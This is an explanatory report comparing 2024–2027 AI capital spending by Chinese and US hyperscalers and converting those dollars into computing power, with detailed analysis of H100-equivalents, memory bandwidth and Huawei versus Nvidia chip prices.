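# Chinese and US hyperscaler AI spending compared in dollars and in computing power

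## What does a comparison of AI capital spending measure?

Capital expenditure, or capex, is the money a company spends on assets it will use for years, such as buildings, servers and chips. The largest technology companies in the United States and China now spend much of their capex on artificial intelligence, and comparing the two countries' totals has become a common way to judge how far apart they are. The Chinese total is usually given as about a tenth of the American one, but in 2026 the ratio ranges from under a tenth to about a fifth, depending on which firms are counted.

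That ratio compares spending, not the computing power, or compute, used to train and run AI models. A dollar buys different amounts of compute in the two countries. Some of the spending also goes to things other than AI, and a firm's capex doesn't cover all the compute it uses.

### The companies and what they buy

A hyperscaler is a company that runs very large data centres for its own services and for cloud customers, who rent computing capacity over a network. The American ones are Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet (Google's parent), Meta and Oracle. *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga of the Bank of Italy, 2026) treats the first three as the core of the group, with 65% of the world's cloud market, and notes that Meta is sometimes counted only as a "quasi-hyperscaler" because it builds mainly for its own apps. The distinction matters little for AI hardware.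 The research organisation Epoch AI estimates that these five companies owned 71% of the AI computing power it tracks at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024.

Their Chinese counterparts are Alibaba, Tencent, ByteDance and Baidu, called the "Chinese platform firms" below. This group excludes Huawei, although Carpinelli and colleagues list its cloud business among the country's largest. A total for the four firms therefore omits whatever Huawei spends on its own data centres.

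Accelerators, the chips that do the AI calculations, are the most expensive item in an AI data centre, but other items make up much of the total cost. Carpinelli and colleagues put the cost of deploying a rack-scale system, in which 72 accelerators and 36 ordinary processors work as one machine, at about $4.5 million. Roughly two-thirds of that pays for the rack, and the rest pays for land, the building, electrical equipment, liquid cooling and other infrastructure. The rack's price also includes networking and other server parts. Epoch AI cites an estimate that these parts made a server with eight Nvidia H100 chips about 38% more expensive than the chips alone, and finds a broadly similar premium on newer racks. Together, these figures suggest that accelerators account for about half of the total cost.

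A company's total capex is a still broader measure because it includes ordinary cloud work such as web hosting, which runs on racks of conventional processors. Companies rarely publish a split between that and AI, and the statements that Carpinelli and colleagues collected for 2025 are vague. Microsoft attributed nearly all of its planned data-centre budget to AI, and Amazon the "vast majority" of its capex. Alphabet said that a majority would go to servers and data centres, without specifying how much of that was for AI. A "majority" could also be 55% or 95%. Any figure for the AI share of spending is therefore partly a judgement, for American companies as much as for Chinese ones.

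### Chips, speed, memory and power

An accelerator performs huge numbers of simple arithmetic operations in parallel. The most important here are Nvidia's GPUs, Google's TPUs and Huawei's Ascend chips. Manufacturers rate them by peak operations per second, which depends on precision, the number of bits the chip uses to represent each value. As a rough rule, halving the precision doubles the speed, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026). Common formats have shrunk from 32 bits to 8 or 4, so a speed rating without its precision is nearly useless for comparing chips.

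These chips are used for training and inference. Training makes a model by repeatedly adjusting its internal numbers, called parameters, using a large body of data. Inference runs the finished model for users and produces its output in small pieces of text called tokens. Training speed depends mostly on how fast a chip can do arithmetic. Inference speed is often limited by memory bandwidth, which is how fast a chip can read its own memory, because the chip has to read the model's parameters for each new token.

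Memory bandwidth limits how fast a chip can generate text for a single user. A model with 70 billion parameters, stored at 8 bits each, fills 70 gigabytes. An H100 reads 3.35 terabytes a second, according to SemiAnalysis' *AI Chips for LLM Inference*, a set of specifications and tests from a semiconductor research firm. It can therefore read the whole model about 48 times a second, which gives a single user about 48 tokens a second however fast the arithmetic is. The later H200 has the same arithmetic speed but reads 4.8 terabytes a second, so the same user gets about 69 tokens a second. Operators ease this limit by serving many users with each reading of the model, which makes arithmetic speed matter more, but they can't remove it. High-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of fast memory beside the processor, supplies the bandwidth. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make most of it, and it is a main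 bottleneck for Chinese chipmakers.

Companies also describe data centres by their power, but the figures can cover different loads. IT power is the power available to the servers, excluding cooling and other building loads, which total power includes. A single accelerator draws around 1,000 watts. A whole AI data centre typically draws about twice the combined rating of its chips because servers, networking and cooling add to the load, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*. A site with one gigawatt of total power therefore runs about half a gigawatt of accelerators.

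Since October 2022, US export rules have limited which advanced AI chips China may buy. The US government has tightened and loosened these limits several times.

### A common unit: the H100-equivalent

The usual unit for adding up different kinds of chips is the H100-equivalent, or H100e. A chip's value in H100e is its peak 8-bit operations per second divided by those of one Nvidia H100, the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024. Epoch AI chose 8-bit precision because AI companies now use it widely for inference and the major labs also train with it.

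Huawei's Ascend 910C, the main Chinese accelerator of 2025, shows how the conversion works and how much it can depend on one assumption. The newsletter ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* counts about 650,000 of these chips and converts them to about 499,000 H100e, or 0.77 each. That ratio comes from Epoch AI's data, which uses an assumed 8-bit speed because Huawei has not published one. Epoch AI doubles the chip's 16-bit rating of about 800 trillion operations per second, since the older 910B is twice as fast at 8-bit, and gets 1,500 to 1,600 trillion. The H100's 8-bit rating is about 1,980 trillion, so the ratio is between 0.76 and 0.81. The assumption is reasonable, but if the 910C were no faster at 8-bit than at 16-bit, each chip would count as only 0.4 H100e and the total would fall by about half.

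The conversion factors below come from Epoch AI and ChinaTalk, or follow from their totals.

| Accelerator | Designer | H100e per chip |
|---|---|---|
| B200 | Nvidia | about 2.5 |
| TPUv7 | Google | about 2.3 |
| H100 | Nvidia | 1 |
| Ascend 910C | Huawei | 0.77 |
| Ascend 910B | Huawei | 0.34 |
| A100 | Nvidia | 0.32 |
| Siyuan 590 | Cambricon | 0.26 |
| H20 | Nvidia, for the Chinese market | 0.15 |

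The bottom row shows the unit's main weakness. Nvidia designed the H20 to comply with the export rules, which at the time capped arithmetic speed, and gave it unusually high memory bandwidth. It counts as 0.15 of an H100, yet ChinaTalk judges it arguably better for inference. Chinese buyers had acquired about 1.5 million H20s by April 2025, so the discrepancy is significant.

Newer American hardware has the same problem on a larger scale. In *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance*, Jason Li (2026) introduced an index for Epoch AI that accounts for memory and communication between chips. According to Nexithon Technologies' *Inference Benchmarks Are Incomparable. Goodput Is the Fix* (2026), an investment site's summary of the index, Nvidia's GB300 has roughly 25 times the inference capacity of an H100 on agentic work, in which a model carries out long tasks in many steps. Its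 8-bit speed is only 2.5 times as high. Part of the difference comes from networking, since the same silicon delivers about 1.9 times as much per chip in linked groups of 72 as in groups of eight. These figures are modelled for one type of workload, and another type would give different multiples. Still, the effect is large enough to change the measured growth rate of the whole industry. In *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, Li found in November 2026 that agentic inference capacity had grown 4.6-fold over a year in which 8-bit compute grew 2.6-fold.

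Errors in the H100e unit can favor either country. If an H20 only matches an H100 at inference, H100e undercounts it by a factor of nearly seven. On the index's figures, H100e undercounts a GB300 by a factor of ten. The net effect on the comparison depends on how many chips of each type each country has.

Software is the other omission. Developers tune a model for particular hardware, and Google Cloud's *AI accelerator performance and benchmarking* warns that a model built for one generation of Nvidia GPUs may not make full use of the next, let alone of another company's chips. Real workloads almost never reach a chip's peak rating. The shortfall is familiar on Nvidia hardware, but ChinaTalk considers the real performance of Huawei's chips and software an open question until independent testers have examined them. H100e figures are therefore less certain for Huawei's Ascend chips than for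 Nvidia GPUs.

Comparisons of computing power use peak performance mostly because it is known or can be estimated for every major accelerator, while there are very few comparable measurements of Chinese and American chips on real workloads. Peak performance is a better measure for training than for inference because training depends more on arithmetic speed.

### From dollars to compute

With a unit in hand, the step from money to computing power is a multiplication. What a group of companies adds in a year equals its capex, times the share of capex that goes to AI, times the compute it gets for each dollar. Dividing the Chinese product by the American one gives:

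> compute ratio = spending ratio × ratio of AI shares × ratio of compute per dollar, plus the capacity that capex does not record

The spending ratio is Chinese capex divided by US capex over the same period. Compute per dollar is a data centre's computing power divided by its total cost, not just the price of its chips. For example, in mid-2026 Epoch AI put Amazon's New Carlisle site in Indiana, which serves the AI company Anthropic, at about $35 billion in capital costs, 1.1 gigawatts of power and 700,000 H100 equivalents (H100e). That is 20,000 H100e per billion dollars.

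The last term in the identity exists because companies can use compute without owning it, a distinction that Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* draws. A firm that buys the $4.5 million rack records its price as capex. A firm that rents an equivalent rack from a major cloud provider pays between $6.6 million and $10.1 million a year, based on list prices that Carpinelli and colleagues gathered, and would normally book the payment as an operating cost. Both firms have the same computing power, but only the first firm's appears in a capex comparison. This omission matters most for remote access, the renting of accelerators in another country, because it lets Chinese firms use chips that they are not allowed to import.

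Here is the identity with invented numbers, apart from the American compute per dollar, which matches New Carlisle's.

| | US firms | Chinese firms | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capex | $100 billion | $10 billion | 0.10 |
| Share that goes to AI | 80% | 60% | 0.75 |
| H100e per billion dollars | 20,000 | 12,000 | 0.60 |
| Compute bought | 1,600,000 H100e | 72,000 H100e | 0.045 |
| Compute rented from others | none | 40,000 H100e | |
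| Compute available | 1,600,000 H100e | 112,000 H100e | 0.07 |

Chinese hyperscalers spend a tenth as much as American ones, but the compute they purchase is less than a twentieth of the American total. Rented capacity raises the compute available to them to 7%. The three factors in the estimate are multiplied, so their errors compound. If each is 20% too high, the product is 73% too high. Rented capacity equals only 2.5% of the American total, but it enlarges the Chinese total by more than half, so including it can change the result of the comparison. It is also the hardest part to observe.

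How to count rented compute also depends on who owns it. If the Chinese firms rent those 40,000 H100e from an American hyperscaler, the chips are already in the American total, and a count of available compute has to subtract them from it. No subtraction is needed if the owner is an independent operator in Malaysia.

Capex is a flow, measured per quarter or per year, and so is the compute it buys. The computing power a country has available at a given moment is a stock, which accumulates over years of purchases. A compute ratio can compare either flows or stocks, and the two ratios can differ widely.

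In AI, newly sold chips change the total stock of computing power unusually fast. Josh You, in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*, estimated in October 2026 that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Epoch AI estimates that the world's total stock tripled during 2025, so two-thirds of the compute in existence at the end of that year was less than a year old. Suppose that Chinese firms start a year with 15% as much compute as American firms, then add only 5% as much as the Americans do while the American stock triples. They end the year with about 8% as much. A ratio of stocks can therefore be badly out of date after only a year.

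Companies also spend money before they get the computing power it buys. They pay builders long before a data centre can take its first server, and chips may sit uninstalled after delivery. A company building many data centres will therefore report high capital spending but, for a while, little computing power to match.

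## How large is the gap in dollars?

The Chinese platform firms that publish their capital spending spend about a tenth as much as their American counterparts. In the third quarter of 2026, Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu reported a combined capex of about $21 billion, while Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta reported $210 billion. These figures exclude ByteDance, which is privately held and may be spending almost as much as the three Chinese firms combined. If ByteDance is included at the highest spending level suggested by press reports, the ratio for all of 2026 is close to a fifth.

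### Estimates for the whole of 2026

Published estimates differ mainly in which Chinese firms they include. The lowest Chinese total comes from a Goldman Sachs chart note reproduced in 华尔街见闻's *AI大战*. Moody's gave a higher estimate in late summer 2026, according to Caixin Global. Rhodium Group's *Examining China's AI Financing*, published in September, gives a third. For US spending alone, *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) adds up the spending plans that four companies gave investors in October.

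| Estimate for 2026 | Chinese side | US side | Spending ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goldman Sachs | $100 billion: Alibaba, Tencent, ByteDance, Baidu | over $750 billion: Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet, Meta, Oracle | 13% |
| Moody's | $140–165 billion: "leading technology companies" | over $785 billion: six largest hyperscalers | 18–21% |
| Rhodium Group | $139 billion (932 billion yuan): platform firms, telecoms and others | about $800 billion: data-centre investment | 17% |
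| Company guidance, October | none | $720–740 billion: Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet, Meta | |

Moody's says US spending is roughly six times Chinese spending, but that matches only the low end of its range for Chinese spending. At the high end, US spending is less than five times as large.

Goldman's Chinese total now looks too low. Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu spent 208 billion yuan in the first half of 2026, according to Rhodium Group, and 139 billion in the third quarter. If the fourth quarter matches the third, they will spend about $72 billion for the year. That would leave only $28 billion of Goldman's $100 billion for ByteDance. In early May, the press expected ByteDance to spend roughly that much, but later reports described a much larger plan. The Goldman note is undated, but its Chinese figure probably predates those later reports.

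It is less clear which firms Rhodium's 932 billion yuan covers. Rhodium attributes the total to 13 listed companies, which it names: Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu; Huawei and three state telecoms firms; the AI developers Zhipu and MiniMax; and four data-centre operators. ByteDance isn't among them, yet Rhodium calls ByteDance's enlarged plan the biggest contributor to this year's growth, which is possible only if the total includes ByteDance. Describing the 13 as listed companies is also inexact, since Huawei isn't listed.

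The figures also suggest that the total includes ByteDance. The three platform firms on the list, Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu, are heading for about 490 billion yuan of capex in 2026. Without ByteDance, the other ten companies would have to spend about 440 billion yuan on AI, nearly as much as those three combined. But if the total included all $70 billion (470 billion yuan) of ByteDance's reported plan, nothing would be left for the other ten. Rhodium therefore probably assumed a smaller sum for ByteDance, or counted only the AI part of the other firms' budgets.

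### The third quarter of 2026

Quarterly accounts are firmer evidence than forecasts because they record money the companies have already committed to equipment and buildings. Tencent's capex comes from its results announcement, *截至二零二六年九月三十日止三个月及九个月业绩公布* (2026), Alibaba's from *云业务利润倍增、千问百亿投入，阿里Q3资本开支504.77亿* (饶, 2026), and Baidu's from *千亿市值互联网巨头，股价跌回五年前* (凤凰网财经, 2026). Microsoft's comes from *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card* (Chittum, 2026), and the other three American figures come from Fitzgerald. The conversion below uses 6.7 yuan to the dollar, the rate at the end of September.

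| Company | Capex, July–September 2026 | In dollars |
|---|---|---|
| Tencent | 81.4 billion yuan | $12.1 billion |
| Alibaba | 50.5 billion yuan | $7.5 billion |
| Baidu | 7.3 billion yuan | $1.1 billion |
| **Three Chinese firms** | **139.2 billion yuan** | **$20.8 billion** |
| Amazon | | $78.7 billion |
| Alphabet | | $51.4 billion |
| Microsoft | | $45.2 billion |
| Meta | | $34.9 billion |
| **Four US firms** | | **$210.2 billion** |

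Alibaba and Tencent together spent 131.9 billion yuan, or 9% of the American total. Adding Baidu raises the share to just under 10%. Amazon spent nearly four times as much as the three Chinese firms combined.

A ratio based on a single quarter is unreliable because Chinese capex varies widely from quarter to quarter. Between the second and third quarters, Tencent's capex rose by more than half, while Alibaba's fell by about 25%, from 67.8 billion yuan, and Baidu's fell by more than a third. In the second quarter, the three firms spent about 132 billion yuan and the four US firms spent about $172 billion, a ratio of about 11%. The ratio fell in the third quarter because US spending grew 22% and Chinese spending grew only about 5%.

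Over a full year, however, Alibaba and Tencent's combined spending rose from 5.5% to 9% of what the four US firms spent. The starting point was the third quarter of 2025, when the two companies spent about 45 billion yuan. Much of the rise came from a rebound at Tencent, which spent just 13 billion yuan in that quarter. Rhodium Group attributes Tencent's low spending in 2025 to difficulty in getting AI chips.

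The Chinese firms are also smaller, which accounts for most of the gap. The investment bank Jefferies calculated that Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu spent 25% of their revenue on capex in the second quarter of 2026, compared with 33% at the American cloud companies, according to 金融界's *中国云厂商资本开支转向智能算力* (2026). If the Chinese firms had matched the American share, their capex that quarter would have been about 15% of the American total instead of 11%.

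### ByteDance and the full-year ratio

ByteDance's reported budget for 2026 rose sharply within six months. In December 2025 the plan was 160 billion yuan, or $23 billion, up from about 150 billion yuan in 2025, according to a Financial Times report summarised by SiliconANGLE (2025). *ByteDance raises 2026 capex by at least 25% amid AI boom* (Feng, 2026), published on 9 May 2026, linked the increase partly to the rising cost of memory. The Decoder's *ByteDance plans over $30 billion for AI expansion* puts the new budget at more than 200 billion yuan. Less than three weeks later, Bloomberg's *ByteDance Weighs Capex of as Much as $70 Billion in AI Push* (2026) reported that the company was considering spending as much as $70 billion.

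ByteDance was discussing $70 billion as a ceiling, according to unnamed people familiar with the matter. In September, *银行“抢着借钱”，字节贷款近2000亿搞AI？* (丁, 2026) still described it as something the company was considering. Bloomberg's sources were probably starting from a broader total than AI infrastructure, because they called $70 billion more than double the previous year's spending, while it is more than triple the 150 billion yuan that the Financial Times reported for 2025. If so, part of the jump from $30 billion to $70 billion is a change of definition.

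The table below adds different figures for ByteDance's spending to the $72 billion that the other three Chinese firms are on course to spend. The US total is $730 billion, the midpoint of the October guidance from Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta.

| ByteDance's capex in 2026 | Chinese total | Spending ratio |
|---|---|---|
| left out | $72 billion | 10% |
| $30 billion (early May report) | $102 billion | 14% |
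| $50 billion (halfway) | $122 billion | 17% |
| $70 billion (the reported ceiling) | $142 billion | 19% |

Replacing the four US firms with Moody's six, at $785 billion, lowers each ratio by only about a percentage point, so whether the ratio is a tenth or a fifth depends much more on ByteDance's spending than on which US firms are counted. Rhodium's description of ByteDance as the largest source of growth is a reason to doubt the $30 billion case. In that case, ByteDance would spend 200 billion yuan, only about 50 billion more than in 2025, while Tencent had already spent 107 billion more in the first nine months of 2026 than in the same months of 2025. The most likely ratio for the four Chinese platform firms is between 15% and 19%.

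### What the capex figures include and leave out

Amazon distorts the American total most because it is also a retailer. Its cloud division, AWS, accounted for $51.1 billion, or 65%, of its $78.7 billion in third-quarter capex. The other $27.6 billion, which covers warehouses, delivery and the rest of the company, is more than the total capex of Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu. Excluding that $27.6 billion raises the three-firm ratio for the quarter from 10% to 11%. The corrected ratio is slightly too high, since Alibaba also runs shops and deliveries, and Tencent's definition of capex includes land, office campuses and intellectual property.

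Capex figures also differ in whether they include finance leases. A finance lease is a long-term rental that accounting rules treat much like a purchase, so the asset goes on the company's books although the company hasn't paid for it up front. Fitzgerald's quarterly totals include these leases, while Amazon's guidance of about $220 billion for 2026 covers only cash capex. Caixin gives Microsoft's second-quarter capex as $31.9 billion, but Fitzgerald's totals and growth rates imply about $41 billion. Finance leases probably explain most of that gap. Using figures that exclude finance leases for American firms makes Chinese spending look relatively larger.

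The choice of measure matters just as much for Tencent. It recorded 81.4 billion yuan of capex in the third quarter but paid out 65.1 billion in cash, according to 钛媒体's *腾讯控股：第三季度录得负自由现金流691亿元* (2026). Recorded capex was 6.3 times its level a year earlier, while cash payments were 3.25 times theirs, based on the growth rate in 东方财富网's *现金流承压算力布局向“准”而行* (2026). Using the cash figure would lower the three-firm ratio to just under 9%.

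Neither measure includes Tencent's prepayments for computing power, which Tencent treats as part of its ordinary operations. This may be the most important omission on the Chinese side. In the second quarter the prepayments came to about 51 billion yuan, nearly as much as Tencent's capex, according to Rhodium Group. In the third quarter they rose to 86 billion yuan, or about $13 billion. That is the difference between Tencent's free cash flow (the cash left after running costs and investment) of minus 69.1 billion yuan and the plus 16.9 billion it would have been without the prepayments. Adding them to capex would raise the three-firm ratio for the third quarter from 10% to 16%.

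That adjustment may go too far. If Tencent is paying early for servers it will own, their cost will enter its capex when they arrive, and adding the prepayments now would count the same servers twice. If it is paying for rented capacity, the cost will never appear in capex. Tencent says the money supports its own models and products as well as its cloud customers, which fits either reading. American companies also have large obligations that capex omits, so adjusting only the Chinese side would bias the ratio. Alphabet alone had promised $924 billion of future purchases at the end of September 2026, although it had yet to pay most of that.

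Differences in financial years also cause errors. Alibaba's year ends in March and Microsoft's in June, so July to September 2026 is the second quarter of Alibaba's fiscal 2027 and the first of Microsoft's. Oracle's year ends in May, and its quarters don't line up with the other companies'. American spending can grow 22% in three months, so a comparison that is one quarter out of step can be wrong by about a fifth. The October guidance avoids this problem for Microsoft because the $170 billion figure covers the calendar year.

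The exchange rate has a smaller effect. 凤凰网科技's *百度第三季度营收308.1亿元 核心AI新业务收入132亿元* (2026) gives Baidu's results with 276.6 billion yuan converted to $41.25 billion, or 6.7 yuan to the dollar. The rate was about 7.3 in 2024, so the same yuan budget is now worth 9% more in dollars. That alone would raise the ratio of Chinese to US spending from 10% to 11%.

### How much of the capex is for AI

Without a published split, the AI share must be estimated from indirect evidence. Alphabet said the "vast majority" of its third-quarter capex was technical infrastructure to support AI. About 65% of that infrastructure spending went to servers and networking equipment and 35% to data centres. Amazon also said the "vast majority" of its 2025 capex was for AI, which is hard to reconcile with AWS's 65% share of the company's capex in the third quarter of 2026 unless the rest of Amazon is also buying a lot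 of AI hardware.

ByteDance's original plan for 2026 set aside more than half of the budget for advanced chips, which is the best clue to AI's share of its spending. Accelerators make up about half the cost of an AI data centre, so the budget was probably almost entirely for AI. Baidu's management told analysts in November that capex would focus strictly on AI, according to DoNews' *百度：资本支出将严格聚焦于AI能力*. Alibaba attributes its increase to more computing capacity, more expensive chip components and extra conventional processors, which it needs for AI agents. Those processors would have counted as ordinary cloud equipment a few years ago, so AI spending has become harder to separate from other cloud spending.

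AI's share of spending can be roughly estimated from the growth in total spending since 2024, assuming that spending on everything else has not risen. The four US firms spent about $250 billion in 2024, or $62.5 billion a quarter. That is 30% of their spending in the third quarter of 2026, which leaves at least 70% for AI. Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu spent an estimated 100 billion yuan in 2024, or 25 billion a quarter. By the same method, their AI share is at least 82%, or at least 73% if their 2024 spending was actually 50% higher than estimated.

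The assumption is crude because some of the 2024 spending was already for AI, which would make the true AI shares higher, and Amazon's spending outside AWS has probably grown, which would make the American share lower. But the method does not show a large difference between the two countries. An AI share of roughly 70–85% is reasonable for each, which puts the ratio of the shares between 0.8 and 1.2. Correcting for AI could therefore move a spending ratio of 17% to between 14% and 20%, but there is no good reason to expect a shift in either direction.

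### From 2024 to 2027

The familiar claim that Chinese hyperscalers spend a tenth as much as their US counterparts fits analysts' estimates from 2024. Silicon UK's *ByteDance Capex Dwarfs Chinese Rivals In AI Spending Boom* reported about 80 billion yuan for ByteDance that year and about 100 billion for Baidu, Alibaba and Tencent together. The total of $25 billion was 10% of what the four US firms spent. That total was probably a little low, because the article appeared before the year ended and Tencent's spending rose in the last months of 2024.

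Rhodium's broader Chinese group gives a longer series, since its 2024 and 2025 totals can be calculated from the 2026 total and the growth rates of 33% in 2025 and 103% in 2026. The four American firms spent $114 billion in the third quarter of 2025, which suggests a little over $400 billion for the year.

| Year | Chinese AI capex (Rhodium Group's group) | Capex of four US firms | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
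| 2024 | $48 billion | $250 billion | 19% |
| 2025 | $64 billion | just over $400 billion | about 15% |
| 2026 | $139 billion | $720–740 billion | 19% |

The levels aren't strictly comparable, since Rhodium counts only AI spending and the American column shows total capex. The trend is more reliable. China fell behind in 2025, when its firms had trouble buying chips, but in 2026 the ratio has roughly returned to its 2024 level. Moody's figure of about $65 billion for Chinese spending in 2025 is almost the same as the one derived here from Rhodium's figures.

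For 2027, Amazon expects to spend "meaningfully more" and Alphabet expects a significant increase. Fitzgerald thinks the four US firms will probably spend $1 trillion combined, and Moody's thinks its group of six could come close. In China, Rhodium forecasts 39% growth, to $193 billion, while Moody's expects spending to stay between $140 billion and $165 billion. The Chinese forecasts equal 14% to 19% of $1 trillion.

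The Chinese companies' own plans don't show which forecast is better. ByteDance might spend up to $100 billion in 2027 if business conditions hold up, according to reports that 丁 cites. Baidu intends to invest faster, but only as customer demand and payback time allow. Alibaba's chief executive, Wu Yongming, said in November 2026 that its heaviest spending would come in 2027 and the first half of 2028, but that changes in countries' rules on computing power might lead it to cut its long-term targets and overall investment plan. Even under Rhodium's higher forecast, the dollar gap would widen from about $590 billion in 2026 to about $800 billion in 2027.

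## How much computing power does a dollar buy in chips?

At early-2026 prices, a dollar spent on Huawei's main AI system bought about half as much peak computing speed and about 70% as much memory bandwidth as a dollar spent on Nvidia's. Huawei has since raised its prices. By September, its newest chip cost two to almost five times as much as Nvidia's for the same peak speed, depending on which reported price is right. Operating data from DeepSeek, a Chinese AI developer, suggest a smaller gap of about 1.9 times for running finished models.

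### Complete systems at early-2026 prices

The best-documented comparison is between Huawei's CloudMatrix 384, which links 384 Ascend 910C chips, and Nvidia's GB200 NVL72, a rack of 72 GPUs. The price, bandwidth and power figures below come from ChinaTalk's *How Much AI Does $1 Get You in China vs America?* The table also includes the DGX H200, an Nvidia server with eight chips, because the US government now licenses some H200 sales to China.

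| System | Price | Peak speed | Memory bandwidth | Power | Cost per H100e | Bandwidth per $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CloudMatrix 384 | $8 million | 296 H100e | 1,229 TB/s | 600 kW | $27,000 | 154 TB/s |
| GB200 NVL72 | $2.6 million | 180 H100e | 576 TB/s | 145 kW | $14,400 | 222 TB/s |
| DGX H200 | $450,000 | 8 H100e | 38 TB/s | 10 kW | $56,000 | 85 TB/s |

Huawei's system has 384 910C chips at 0.77 H100e each, or 296 H100e in all, and costs about $27,000 per H100e. Nvidia's rack has 72 GPUs at 2.5 H100e each, or 180 H100e in all, and costs about $14,400 per H100e. Huawei's system therefore costs 1.9 times as much for the same peak speed and 1.4 times as much for the same memory bandwidth.

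ChinaTalk allows for an error of about 10% in the prices. If the two prices were wrong in opposite directions, the 1.9 could be anything from 1.5 to 2.3. Carpinelli and colleagues' figures imply a rack price nearer $3 million, which would lower the 1.9 to 1.6.

The 910C's speed is a larger uncertainty. The chip has no native support for the 8-bit floating-point format that newer models use, according to Epoch AI, and DeepSeek has had to convert its models to 8-bit integers to run them on the chip. If a workload can't be converted and has to run at 16 bits, each 910C counts as only 0.4 H100e, and Huawei's system costs 3.6 times as much per H100e as Nvidia's.

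The H200 does badly on both measures, which is surprising given how much Chinese firms want it. ChinaTalk concludes that it would give a Chinese data centre a similar speed per dollar to an American one, but ChinaTalk's own hardware figures don't support that. They compare a 400-megawatt site filled with each system in turn, using estimates of the speed that memory bandwidth would allow. The H200 servers cost $13.8 billion and deliver about 227,000 petaFLOPS (a petaFLOPS is a thousand trillion operations per second). The GB200 racks deliver 248,000 for $5.6 billion, and the CloudMatrix systems 128,000 for $4.2 billion. Per million dollars, that is 16 petaFLOPS for the H200, 44 for the GB200 and 31 for CloudMatrix. The H200's advantage over CloudMatrix is that it gets 77% more speed from the same electricity supply.

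### Why operations and bandwidth give different answers

How far memory bandwidth limits a chip's speed depends on the program's arithmetic intensity, the number of operations it performs for each byte it reads from memory. The chip runs at its peak speed or at its memory bandwidth multiplied by the arithmetic intensity, whichever is lower.

Huawei's Ascend 950DT, due in the last quarter of 2026, performs about 1,000 trillion 8-bit operations a second and reads 4 terabytes a second from memory. Nvidia's B300 performs about 5,000 trillion and reads 8 terabytes.

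| Operations per byte | 950DT (trillion operations/s) | B300 (trillion operations/s) | B300's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 400 | 800 | 2.0 times |
| 250 | 1,000 | 2,000 | 2.0 times |
| 400 | 1,000 | 3,200 | 3.2 times |
| 625 or more | 1,000 | 5,000 | 5.0 times |

Up to 250 operations per byte, memory bandwidth limits both chips, and the B300 is twice as fast. From 625 upwards, both run at their peak computing speed, and the B300 is five times as fast. Generating text for a few users at a time falls near the top of the table. Serving many users at once raises the number of operations per byte. Reading a long prompt does too, because the chip can process all of the prompt's tokens together.

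Huawei has designed its products around this difference. It sells the same processor in two versions, the 950DT and the 950PR. The 950PR has cheaper memory, which can be read at only 1.6 terabytes a second, and is meant for reading prompts, the work that slow memory slows down least. This saves the scarce high-bandwidth memory for the 950DT, which generates the text.

Operations and bandwidth have also grown at different rates. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) found that the 16-bit speed of Nvidia's data-centre chips has doubled every 1.4 years and their memory bandwidth about every 3.3 years. At those rates, a company four years behind Nvidia would trail it by a factor of seven in operations but only 2.3 in bandwidth. Epoch AI thinks Huawei's chips are three to four years behind, and the actual gaps are close to those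 figures, at five to seven times in operations, depending on precision, and two times in bandwidth.

### What Huawei charges now

Huawei's 950DT counts as about 0.5 H100e, less than the 910C's 0.77, because it contains less silicon. Huawei cut each chip from two pieces of about 665 square millimetres in the 910C to two of about 400 in the 950 series, probably because its Chinese manufacturer, SMIC, produces fewer defective chips at the smaller size. However, the 950DT reads memory 25% faster than the 910C and supports 8-bit and 4-bit floating-point formats.

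Before any firm price was available, Epoch AI assumed $20,000 for a 950DT and $40,000 for Nvidia's B300. At those prices, the two chips give the same bandwidth per dollar, but the B300 gives 2.5 times as many 8-bit operations per dollar and 3.4 times as many 4-bit operations.

Two reports from September 2026 give very different prices for the Huawei chips. China Economic Review's *Chinese chipmakers raise prices as memory shortage hits* (2026) cites Reuters' sources, who said Huawei had raised its asking price above 250,000 yuan ($37,255) per chip. That was 20% to 50% more than it had quoted two months earlier, depending on the contract. AsiaAI.FYI's *DeepSeek's Huawei Order* (2026) describes a DeepSeek order for 160,000 of the chips at an estimated $2.56 billion, or $16,000 each.

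| Chip and price | Cost per H100e | Bandwidth per $1 million |
|---|---|---|
| B300 at $40,000 | $16,000 | 200 TB/s |
| 950DT at $16,000 (DeepSeek's order) | $32,000 | 250 TB/s |
| 950DT at $20,000 (Epoch AI's assumption) | $40,000 | 200 TB/s |
| 950DT at $37,255 (September asking price) | $74,000 | 107 TB/s |

The Chinese disadvantage in operations per dollar is 2.0 to 4.6 times. For bandwidth per dollar, the estimates range from a Chinese advantage of 25% to a disadvantage of 1.9 times.

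A bulk discount could explain part of the difference between the two prices, but probably not all of it, since even the July quotes work out at $25,000 to $31,000. The prices may also be for different versions of the chip. Shan and Patel (2026) report in *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis* that the 950PR and 950DT come in many variants, with different numbers of cores and amounts of memory. Only a fraction of Huawei's processors and memory stacks meet the full specification, so the company sorts both into grades and pairs weaker memory with weaker processors. Epoch AI expects the 950DTs shipped in 2026 to have 96 gigabytes of memory instead of 144. A price or speed quoted for a 950DT therefore means little without the chip's grade.

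### Dearer memory on both sides

High-bandwidth memory caused Huawei's price increase, and it costs far more in China than elsewhere. The investment research firm Bernstein puts the Chinese price of HBM3E, a recent generation, at five times the overseas price, according to 快科技's *CUDA护城河被华为+DeepSeek干掉一半* (2026). Epoch AI uses $15 a gigabyte as a deliberately low estimate for smuggled memory. If $15 were the normal overseas price, the 144 gigabytes in a full 950DT would cost about $2,200 abroad and $10,800 in China. The $8,600 difference falls within the range of Huawei's summer price increase, $6,200 to $12,400.

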